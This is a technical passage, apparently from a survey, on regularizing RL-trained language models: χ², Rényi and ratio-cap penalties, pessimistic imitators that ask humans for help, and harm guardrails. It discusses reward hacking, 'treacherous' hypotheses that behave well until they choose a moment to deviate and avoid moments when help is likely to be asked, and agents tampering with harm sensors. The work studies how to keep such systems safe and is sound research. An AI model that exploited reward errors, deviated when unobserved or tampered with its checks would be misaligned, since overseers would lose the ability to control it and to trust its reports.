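|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
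| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Much of the improvement comes from comparing states, regardless of the divergence. On the glucose task, a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9, nearly as good as χ². χ² added a great deal only in the tomato task, where KL on states and actions scored 6.86. In the chat setting, a single reply is the whole episode, so comparing states makes no difference. χ² beat KL by 0.13 there, which is weak evidence for language models because the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27.

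Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which developers don't have. This gives χ² and occupancy penalties a practical advantage, because they worked over a wider range of strengths.

### Rewards learned from too few comparisons

A learned reward can be accurate on average under β and very wrong about replies that β seldom gives. If its typical (root-mean-square) error under β is ε, the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument limits its average error under another policy:

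E_π[ |error| ] ≤ ε·√(1 + χ²(π‖β))

With a typical error of 0.01 and a χ² of 99, the average error under π is at most 0.1. No formula of this kind holds for KL. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the χ² bound to improve Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on pairs of replies that people have compared, using the KL-tilted formula to do without a separate reward model. In that formula, a reply's reward is λ·ln z plus a constant, where z is the reply's density ratio. The paper's method, χPO, replaces ln z with z + ln z, a one-line change to the program that is equivalent to penalizing χ² and KL together.

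The change limits how far any ratio can grow. Suppose rewards differ by at most R. Ratios average one under β, so some reply has a ratio of at most 1, and for that reply z + ln z is at most 1. For every other reply, z + ln z can be larger by at most R/λ. The largest ratio is therefore at most

1 + R/λ

whereas under a KL penalty it can approach exp(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, that is 21 instead of 485 million. If the rewards of a thousand replies add up, so that R is 1,000, a penalty of this kind on the whole episode still caps the ratio at 20,001.

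In an example adapted from their paper, the base policy gives a plain lesson (reward 0.5) half the time. It also gives an excellent lesson (reward 1) and a terrible one (reward 0), each with probability 1 in 20,000. A set of 10,000 comparisons may well include neither, so the learner can mistake one for the other. If it does, then at λ = 0.054 the KL policy gives the terrible lesson about half the time. The χPO policy gives it at most once in 1,000 lessons, because it can make a lesson at most about 19 times as likely as it is under the base policy.

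More generally, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, meaning any policy with a small χ² divergence from the base. The data needed grows with that policy's χ² divergence, whereas for DPO-style methods it typically grows with the largest χ² divergence of any policy the model could represent. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that human choices follow a standard statistical model of preference, and that the network can represent the ideal regularized policy. Its error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

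In tests on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o compared summaries from χPO and DPO with a baseline. At a common setting of λ = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent, a difference within the noise. After four passes at the same λ, the figures were 48.0 and 38.0 percent. With λ = 0.005 and four passes, they were 51.6 and 0.5 percent. χPO was therefore much more robust to bad settings, although its best result was hardly better than DPO's. Part of this robustness comes from also staying closer to the base policy in KL at the same λ.

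### Rewards with heavy tails

Catastrophic Goodhart depends on KL's small penalty for rare misbehavior. In the earlier example with tail t⁻³, a policy raised the mean reward by 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million. Capping χ² at 1 would limit the rise in mean reward in that example to one standard deviation, or 0.87.

This protection requires the reward to have finite variance. With a tail of t^(−1.5), the variance is infinite, and a policy can again gain any amount of reward at a χ² near zero. A divergence of higher order a requires only a finite average of |r|^(a/(a−1)), so any order above 3 is enough for this tail. A ratio cap requires only a finite average reward.

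Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a bound for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale. A θ below 1 allows heavy tails, though not power laws like those just described. If the Rényi divergence is at most D, the expected reward can rise by at most a constant times (D + constant)^(1/θ), plus another constant. The bound applies to the proxy reward, including its errors, so it rules out unlimited inflation of the score, but the entire permitted increase could still come from errors.

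They also derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only the highest-scoring replies, the solution is

π(x) ∝ β(x)·max(0, r(x) − t)^(1/(a−1))

for some threshold t. Replies that score below t disappear. Above t, the multiplier grows as a power of the reward, where the KL solution grows exponentially. At order 2 it grows in a straight line, so a glitch that beats the threshold by a thousand times as much as a good reply gets a thousand times its multiplier. At order 4 it gets ten times. As the order rises further, the exponent approaches zero and every reply above the threshold gets the same multiplier, which makes the policy a quantilizer.

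In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 prevented the collapse that occurred under KL. The score from the stronger reward model usually rose and levelled off. The same happened when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward instead of raising it to a power. But they kept λ at 1, and at these orders a Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. The penalty in the Rényi runs was therefore stronger as well as differently shaped. A fair test would compare the methods with each at its own best λ.

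With a penalty of order 2 or 4 in the gibberish attack, the second model's score no longer fell as the target's score rose, and both scores leveled off. This is little evidence that the output had improved, because both models were scoring scrambled text. The experiment does suggest that higher orders slow the search for extreme scores, because the upper tail of the target's scores was thinner, especially at order 4.

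### Penalizing only unfamiliar text

All the measures so far discourage every departure from β, including departures that the reward model can score accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes penalizing only text unlike the reward model's training data. The method gives the reward model an extra output that predicts the next token in that data. If the policy picks a token that this output treats as impossible, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value, while familiar tokens keep their ordinary value.

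A check on replies generated during RL supports the idea. The reward model agreed with a larger "gold" model on 75.9 percent of comparisons when the replies contained only familiar tokens, and on 58.1 percent when they contained at least one unfamiliar token. In training, the method kept improving the gold score at KL distances where the score declined under a KL penalty.

This method, however, does not limit how much training can raise the probability of a familiar reply, and a threat can consist entirely of words that are ordinary in their context. Data for reward models also includes replies that people rejected, so some threats may count as familiar. The method then relies on the reward model to give them low scores. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that a prompt unlike any in the data may have no familiar reply.

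### What stricter limits cost

A stricter measure also restricts harmless changes. Suppose a policy makes many choices between two equally likely explanations, and the useful change is to shift the odds to 60–40 each time. A limit of 10 nats on the whole episode allows about 500 such shifts under KL, 255 at order 2 and 54 under a ratio cap. If the useful change is instead to choose one explanation with certainty, all three measures allow 14. So a cap most restricts a policy that improves a little everywhere, which is the kind of improvement developers often want.

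How much performance this loses depends on the task. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the χ² penalty on states and actions captured 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task.

Tail measures are also harder to estimate. Suppose π makes a threat once in 10,000 conversations and β once in a billion. Those threats contribute 10 to the χ² divergence and about 0.001 nats to the KL. A sample of 1,000 conversations from π has a 90 percent chance of containing no threats, in which case the χ² estimate misses the 10. For visited states, the ratios themselves are also unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues infer them from the output of a separate network trained to distinguish the two policies' states. If the sample from β contains no examples of a state, the training data can't show whether β reaches it once in a million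 times or once in a billion.

For text, developers can enforce a cap without estimating the ratio, because a language model gives the exact probability it assigns to each token. They can draw a reply x from π and accept it with probability min(1, C·β(x)/π(x)). If they reject it, they send a reply drawn from β instead. No reply is then more than C + 1 times as likely as it is under β. An agent that acts in steps can keep a running product of its ratios and limit the ratio of each new action to the cap divided by that product. This requires keeping β in memory alongside π and running both models, which is a moderate overhead for a limit that holds on every input.

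### The base policy's own probabilities

Even a perfectly enforced cap limits π only relative to β, not relative to people. Ratio caps combine better than KL limits. If π never exceeds C times β, and β never exceeds C′ times the trusted policy τ, then π never exceeds C·C′ times τ. But training β on transcripts doesn't establish a value for C′. If β gives any probability to an action people never take, no finite C′ exists.

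Cohen and colleagues' theorem also holds when KL divergence is replaced by a higher-order Rényi divergence or a ratio cap. Their proof limits the largest density ratio to 2^Δ, so the reward-seeking policy's Rényi divergence from the imitator is at most Δ·ln 2 nats at every order. If the theorem's KL budget is large enough to permit that policy, an equally large limit on the order-2 divergence or on the log of the density ratio also permits it.

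The stricter measures help when budgets are smaller. Suppose the imitator gives a simple harmful policy a weight of 2⁻³⁰, and nothing else in the mixture behaves that way. A KL budget of 10 nats allows π to follow the harmful policy about half the time, while a whole-episode cap of e¹⁰ limits the probability to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A cap of 2³⁰ would allow π to follow it every time.

A ratio cap also limits useful behavior. Always choosing the better of two equally likely options doubles the ratio, so 30 such choices in an episode need a cap of 2³⁰. Developers who want that much improvement over the imitator have to accept a cap that also permits the harmful policy. A cap of e¹⁰ allows 14 such choices, which may be plenty for a short lesson but is very little for an agent that works for a week.

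If each conversation has its own cap, the risk still adds up over many conversations. At a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per conversation, π would follow the harmful policy in about 20 of a million conversations. A single cap over all of them would prevent this, but it would leave almost no room to improve any one conversation.

The tightest possible cap is C = 1, where π is identical to β and the harmful policy keeps its weight of 2⁻³⁰. If the imitator fits badly and makes a threat once in a thousand conversations, no cap can guarantee a lower rate than that, and guaranteeing one would require a different base policy.

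## Imitators that are pessimistic and ask for help

A Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to actions a human wouldn't take because it averages the predictions of every hypothesis about the demonstrator that the data haven't ruled out. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces the average with a minimum. Its imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks the human to act the rest of the time. Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the base policy.

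### The lowest plausible probability

Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The developers choose α, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α admits more hypotheses. If M_α(h) is the set of plausible hypotheses after history h, the pessimistic imitator gives action x the probability

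ν_α(x|h) = min { ν(x|h) : ν in M_α(h) }

These minimums usually add up to less than one. The shortfall, θ(h) = 1 − Σₓ ν_α(x|h), is the probability that the imitator asks for help, in which case the human chooses the action.

Suppose a student tells the teaching assistant something that no transcript covers. A teacher might give an ordinary reply or a cautious one, or do something drastic, such as ending the course. Three hypotheses about the teacher remain:

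| | Weight | Ordinary | Cautious | Drastic | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Bayesian mixture | – | 0.675 | 0.306 | 0.019 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

With α = 0.05, hypothesis B needs a weight of at least 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 and qualifies. Hypothesis C needs at least 0.05 and is excluded. The mixture assigns the drastic action a probability of 0.019, which an optimizer could raise to 0.5 with a KL divergence of about 1.3 nats from the mixture. The pessimistic imitator assigns the action zero probability because hypothesis A does.

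The result depends heavily on α. At 0.1, B drops out too, and the imitator copies A without ever asking. At 0.01 or below, all three hypotheses are plausible and each action is ruled out by at least one of them, so the imitator always asks.

### Why closeness to this imitator means closeness to the human

Suppose that the true hypothesis, the one that matches the trusted policy τ, is always in the plausible set. A minimum can't exceed any member of the set, so ν_α(x|h) ≤ τ(x|h) for every action. Multiplying along a whole course of actions preserves the inequality. For everything that the optimized policy π might do, then, ln(π/ν_α) is at least ln(π/τ), and averaging over what π does gives

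KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

So any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the human teachers. If the teachers would never take some action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and so does every policy at a finite KL divergence from the imitator. The inequality also applies to ratio caps, because if a policy's probabilities never exceed C times ν_α, they never exceed C times τ.

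Using a pessimistic imitator that asks for help closes the gap between the model and the humans but leaves the other two open. If real teachers make a threat in one of every billion conversations, a KL limit of 10 nats still allows the model to make threats in about half of its conversations, and an error in the reward can favor those threats.

The optimized policy must also be able to ask for help. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, a policy that always acts has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/(1−θ)) from it at each decision. This minimum is 0.22 nats in the example with α = 0.05, and it is infinite wherever the imitator always asks. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a history interrupted by a refusal to act could be given a utility of zero, which would encourage the optimizer to act whenever its KL limit allows. Ideally, a human would take over when it refuses.

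Taking the minimum also changes what happens in the example of the teacher who might fall silent for good in 2030. With α = 10⁻⁷, both the ordinary hypothesis and the switch hypothesis, which had a weight of 10⁻⁶, are plausible. When 2030 arrives, the imitator gives silence the one-in-a-million probability it has under the ordinary hypothesis and gives every other reply zero, so it almost certainly asks for help. Anything the teacher then says refutes the switch hypothesis. With α = 0.001, the switch hypothesis was never in the plausible set, so the imitator carries on as usual.

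In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's version, only actions that the human chose change the weights. A policy that falls silent for a thousand turns has a KL divergence of about 13,800 nats from the imitator, compared with 13.8 from the Bayesian mixture. In the later paper, Cohen and colleagues compute the weights from the whole history and assume that the true hypothesis stays in the set. That assumption could fail if the policy's own actions counted as evidence about the teacher. With α = 10⁻⁷, three silent turns would push the ordinary hypothesis out of the set. The KL divergence would then total 41 nats, and further silence would add nothing to it. The restriction to human actions is therefore essential when an optimizer chooses some of the actions.

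### Keeping the true hypothesis in the set

The guarantee needs a small enough α. Let w(τ) be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If

α < δ·w(τ),

then the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The reason is that the human's actions are rarely strong evidence against the true hypothesis. When the human takes action x, the true hypothesis's weight is multiplied by τ(x|h)/ξ(x|h), where ξ is the Bayesian mixture. The inverse of the weight is multiplied by ξ(x|h)/τ(x|h), which averages at most one over the human's choices, so the inverse weight never rises in expectation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the price of a stock that no one can expect to profit from holding. If such a price had more than a δ chance of ever rising by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to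 profit by buying the stock and selling it at that point. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight never falls below δ·w(τ), which is above α.

In the example, suppose that hypothesis C is true and has a prior weight of 0.01. With α = 0.05, the imitator gives an ordinary reply half the time, although this teacher would never give one. Keeping C in the set with 98 percent certainty requires α below 0.0002.

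If α = 0.0001 and A is true, the imitator asks for help on the first decision. If the teacher gives an ordinary reply, that rules out C, and from then on the imitator asks 20 percent of the time. Each answer gives an average of 0.149 nats of evidence for A over B. If the hypotheses keep making the same predictions, removing B takes about 44 more answers, over about 220 decisions. After that, the imitator no longer asks.

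No choice of α helps if the true hypothesis isn't in the class. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name this as a main weakness of their results and accept that any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They think a good approximation in the class would plausibly be enough, but they don't prove it. The danger is that all the hypotheses could be wrong in the same way. For example, if none of them allows for a teacher leaving the building when a fire alarm sounds, they may all predict that the lesson continues, and the imitator won't ask for help.

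### How often the imitator asks

A policy that always asked for help would satisfy the safety guarantee trivially. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore also prove a limit on asking. If the human has |A| possible actions and θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A|·α⁻³·(24/w(τ) + 12)

The sum covers the imitator's whole future. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must approach zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion.

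The bound is far too loose to be useful for planning. With the example's three actions, α = 0.0001 and a weight of 0.9 on the true hypothesis, it is about 116 trillion, whereas the cubes in the example add up to about 3. The bound guarantees an average asking rate below 1 percent only after about 10²⁰ decisions. It also grows as the fourth power of 1/w(τ), because it depends on both w(τ) and α, and α has to shrink along with w(τ). One more bit in the description of the true hypothesis therefore makes the bound about 16 times as large. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

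The results are much better in their toy example. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, giving 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as they fit the correct set.

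Across 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Only about three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, so the imitator asked on about 4 percent of those. The theorem's bound for this case is around 10⁵⁰.

This example is an easy case, however, because each hypothesis predicts constant probabilities, so a few dozen answers about a client are usually enough to reveal a wrong one. None of the hypotheses matches the employee's behavior perfectly until a particular date and then departs from it.

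### What the imitator does without an optimizer

The minimum rule also limits how much the imitator can misbehave on its own. It takes action x with probability ν_α(x|h), and it asks for help with probability θ, in which case the human takes x with probability τ(x|h). The total probability of x is at most (1 + θ)·τ(x|h), which is at most twice the human's probability. So if a teacher would make a threat on at most one turn in a billion, whatever the situation, the chance of any threat in a million turns is at most 0.2 percent, as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set.

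Harm that builds up over many steps is harder to limit, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that KL(imitator‖demonstrator), the direction that matters for safety, grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step goes to zero while the total may keep growing. They then show that any event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. But with the figures from the three-hypothesis example, the theorem gives no useful limit over a thousand steps unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. An event that the demonstrator would never cause has a probability of exactly zero under the imitator too.

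These two theorems assume that the world responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. A student who behaves differently after learning that the teacher is a machine would violate that assumption.

### Hypotheses that wait for their moment

Cohen announced the result on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a model found by a learning process doesn't pursue goals of its own. A model with its own goals might predict well until a wrong prediction would serve them. As a hypothesis about a teacher, it would resemble the reward-seeking twins in Cohen and colleagues' later theorem.

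In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano constructed a case in which the imitator has to ask a huge number of questions. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, which no one can identify beforehand, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which recommend the right action. Every decision therefore splits the hypotheses N − 1 to one, and the imitator has to ask each time because it can't tell whether the lone hypothesis is the true one. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w(τ), and Christiano expects w(τ) to be astronomically small for a realistic model of a person.

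Cohen accepted the example and said the proven bound is even worse, but doubted that real hypotheses are so well matched. Most wrong hypotheses make many ordinary mistakes. If each human action rules out about half of them, the true hypothesis's weight doubles each time, and a few hundred actions can raise it from 2⁻³⁰⁰ to near one. After that, the important quantity is the weight of the treacherous hypotheses relative to the true one.

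The two disagreed about that ratio. Cohen argued that a treacherous hypothesis has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate, so it should take more bits to describe than the truth. Christiano replied that a program isn't always longer than its parts. A short program might find the right model of the human by searching for it, while a direct description of that model would be much longer. If models take a trillion bits to describe, Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the treacherous hypothesis were 100 bits shorter than the truth, and asking the 2¹⁰⁰ questions this would require is infeasible.

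Many treacherous hypotheses might choose the same moment to deviate from human behavior, such as the one with the most at stake, and a single question would then refute all of them. Christiano thought that competent hypotheses would avoid a moment when the imitator was likely to ask, and Evan Hubinger suggested that they might coordinate. Cohen doubted that they would, because a hypothesis gains nothing for itself by helping to exhaust the human's patience.

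Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule that asks fewer questions. Suppose that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least w and that all the malign hypotheses together have at most m. With two possible actions and a human who never acts at random, the imitator acts only if the surviving weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than m, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other. Otherwise it asks. At first, each answer removes about half the surviving weight, and later each removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of w or more. The total is roughly

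log(1/m) + m/w

If m is one in a million and w is one in a billion, the total is about 20 questions plus 1,000. Christiano agreed that this settles the matter for humans who never act at random. For humans who sometimes do, he expected the second term to become (m/w)², which is a million questions in this example. He also thought that m/w might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy's rule also requires developers to know a limit on the weight of malign hypotheses, whereas Cohen's requires only a lower limit on w(τ).

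In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, including one by Christiano and one about deceptive models. Their position is compatible with the criticism of KL regularization, because an imitator sampled by itself takes a one-in-a-billion action only once in a billion times, while an optimizer searches for such actions.

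### Ensembles in place of a posterior

No one can compute the plausible set for a class as broad as all programs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that restricting the class to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable, but it is still very far from practical. When Cohen and colleagues published their paper in 2025, a tractable approximation was an open problem, and they knew of no leading language model trained along these lines.

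The obvious substitute for the posterior is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), small ensembles are commonly used this way in offline RL, where an agent learns from a fixed record of behavior. Each network gets equal weight, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. A pessimistic imitator would give each action the lowest probability that any network gives it.

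Even if the networks were perfect samples from the posterior, a small ensemble would miss unlikely hypotheses. An ensemble needs about 3,000 networks to have a 95 percent chance of including a hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a thousand, and about three million for a weight of one in a million. The true hypothesis might well be that unlikely in a new situation, which is why the theory calls for a small α.

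Real ensembles are unlikely to be perfect samples. In the Alignment Forum debate, Hubinger argued that gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, finds whichever good model is easiest to reach, and that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, probably more so as they grow. Kosoy suggested varying the networks' starting points or adding noise to training. Vlad Mikulik also raised the concern that the networks might share errors. Cohen agreed that they could, and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction but don't endorse them where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

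Neural networks also rarely assign any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose three networks assign probabilities of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion to making a threat during a conversation. Using the minimum instead of the average lowers the probability from about one in 3,000 to one in a billion. This is a large improvement, but an optimizer with a KL limit of 10 nats could still make the threat.

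### Relying on the person who answers

The guarantee compares the imitator with what the human does, including the human's mistakes. If teachers give dangerous advice to one distressed student in a thousand, the true hypothesis predicts this and the imitator may copy it. Asking for help doesn't reduce this risk if the same teachers answer.

The human also has to be available when the imitator asks for help. A teaching assistant can tell a student to wait until morning, but a car in traffic can't always stop while its owner reads a message. Christiano and Kosoy also discussed whether waiting is always safe, since many well-behaved systems might stop at the same moment while others keep acting.

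Koen Holtman, another commenter, gave an example in which α is badly chosen and the human becomes absent. Suppose there are 10 billion equally likely hypotheses that agree until a certain day, when all the false ones predict an action that kills the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻⁴, the set of plausible hypotheses holds only 10,000 of them, so the probability that it includes the true one is one in a million. Almost certainly, then, all the hypotheses in the set predict the fatal action, and the imitator takes it without asking. Later questions get no reply, which the imitator interprets as the demonstrator preferring to do nothing. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the set includes all the hypotheses, and the imitator asks in time. Holtman accepted that the method works in that case, but his example shows how badly it can fail if the developers overestimate w(τ). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general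 guidance on estimating it.

### Useful acts that no human would perform

Developers want advanced AI systems partly because they might do things that people can't. Critics object that a rule against doing what no human would do also forbids those things. A reward for curing malaria or winning a chess game still makes sense when the system succeeds through steps no person would have thought of, but a model of human behavior gives little guidance about such steps.

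Cohen and colleagues largely concede this. They say their method leads to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and that they have no plan for going further.

A policy can achieve some superhuman performance by consistently choosing the best of many human actions. Suppose that in each position of a chess game, strong players choose equally often among three moves, and a policy always finds the best of the three. It plays only moves that those players make, but over 40 moves it would probably beat any of them. Its KL divergence from them is 40·ln 3, or about 44 nats. If the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, a KL limit that high might also allow some simple strategy that no player would ever use, whereas with an ideal pessimistic imitator it allows only what players do at least occasionally. A better base policy therefore lets developers set a looser limit and get more improvement.

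Kosoy proved something similar in 2019 for an agent that learns with help from an adviser. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) summarizes the result as showing that the agent can approach the best possible reward even if the adviser is mediocre, as long as the adviser takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result also requires a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

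One could also imitate a person assisted by copies of the imitator, then repeat the process with the improved system. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter worried that small errors would accumulate over the rounds. Cohen expected the safety bounds to still apply but to grow with each round, and Kosoy thought a more cautious value of α could compensate.

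### Bounding harm instead of copying people

Bengio and colleagues apply the same kind of pessimism to predictions of harm. Their hypotheses are theories of how the world works, and each gives a probability that a proposed action would cause harm. A guardrail finds the highest of these probabilities among the theories in the plausible set and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

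Suppose the risk from an unusual medical treatment is 0.1, 2 and 90 percent under three theories with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The weighted average is 1.2 percent. The guardrail's estimate is 2 percent with α = 0.05 and 90 percent with α = 0.005. The guardrail allows even a treatment that no doctor would have thought of if it is safe under every plausible theory, so this approach avoids much of the loss of superhuman performance.

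In exchange, the system needs information about harm, which it may misinterpret. One theory might be that the harm signal measures actual harm, and another that it shows whatever the equipment records. As long as the equipment works, no data can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the plausible set. If tampering with the equipment is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

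Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and the agent had to learn which of them increased the reward. A reward above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the episode, so seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, so pessimism had no clear advantage in this test. However, the agent wasn't searching for weaknesses in the guardrail, and the theoretical case for pessimism is strongest when an optimizer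 does that. One of the open problems Bengio and colleagues list is that an agent might find loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

Pessimism can also apply to the reward. Cohen's Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, describes an idealized reinforcement learner trained with a human mentor's help. A sufficiently pessimistic version of this agent would probably avoid causing any given new event that the mentor would never cause.

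### Asking for help without a posterior

Plaut and colleagues do not use Bayesian hypotheses. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its world, where some mistakes are permanent. For example, it may have to choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. The agent cannot work out which is which from what it has seen, so it needs either prior knowledge or someone to ask.

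The agent can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current situation. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has already answered. This relies on an assumption called local generalization, which is that what the agent learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. Regret is the difference between the total reward that the mentor and the agent would expect from the same starting point. As the number of steps grows, both the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), dealt with avoiding catastrophe but not with earning reward.

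This result is stronger than Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's in one respect, because it needs no posterior and no guess about the prior weight of the truth. But the agent needs a measure of similarity that reflects which differences matter, since two messages from a student may differ by a single word and call for completely different replies.

Learning is also slow when situations vary in many ways. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the guaranteed regret per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. Language models represent each piece of text with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee would be useful for them only if far fewer numbers could capture the differences that matter.
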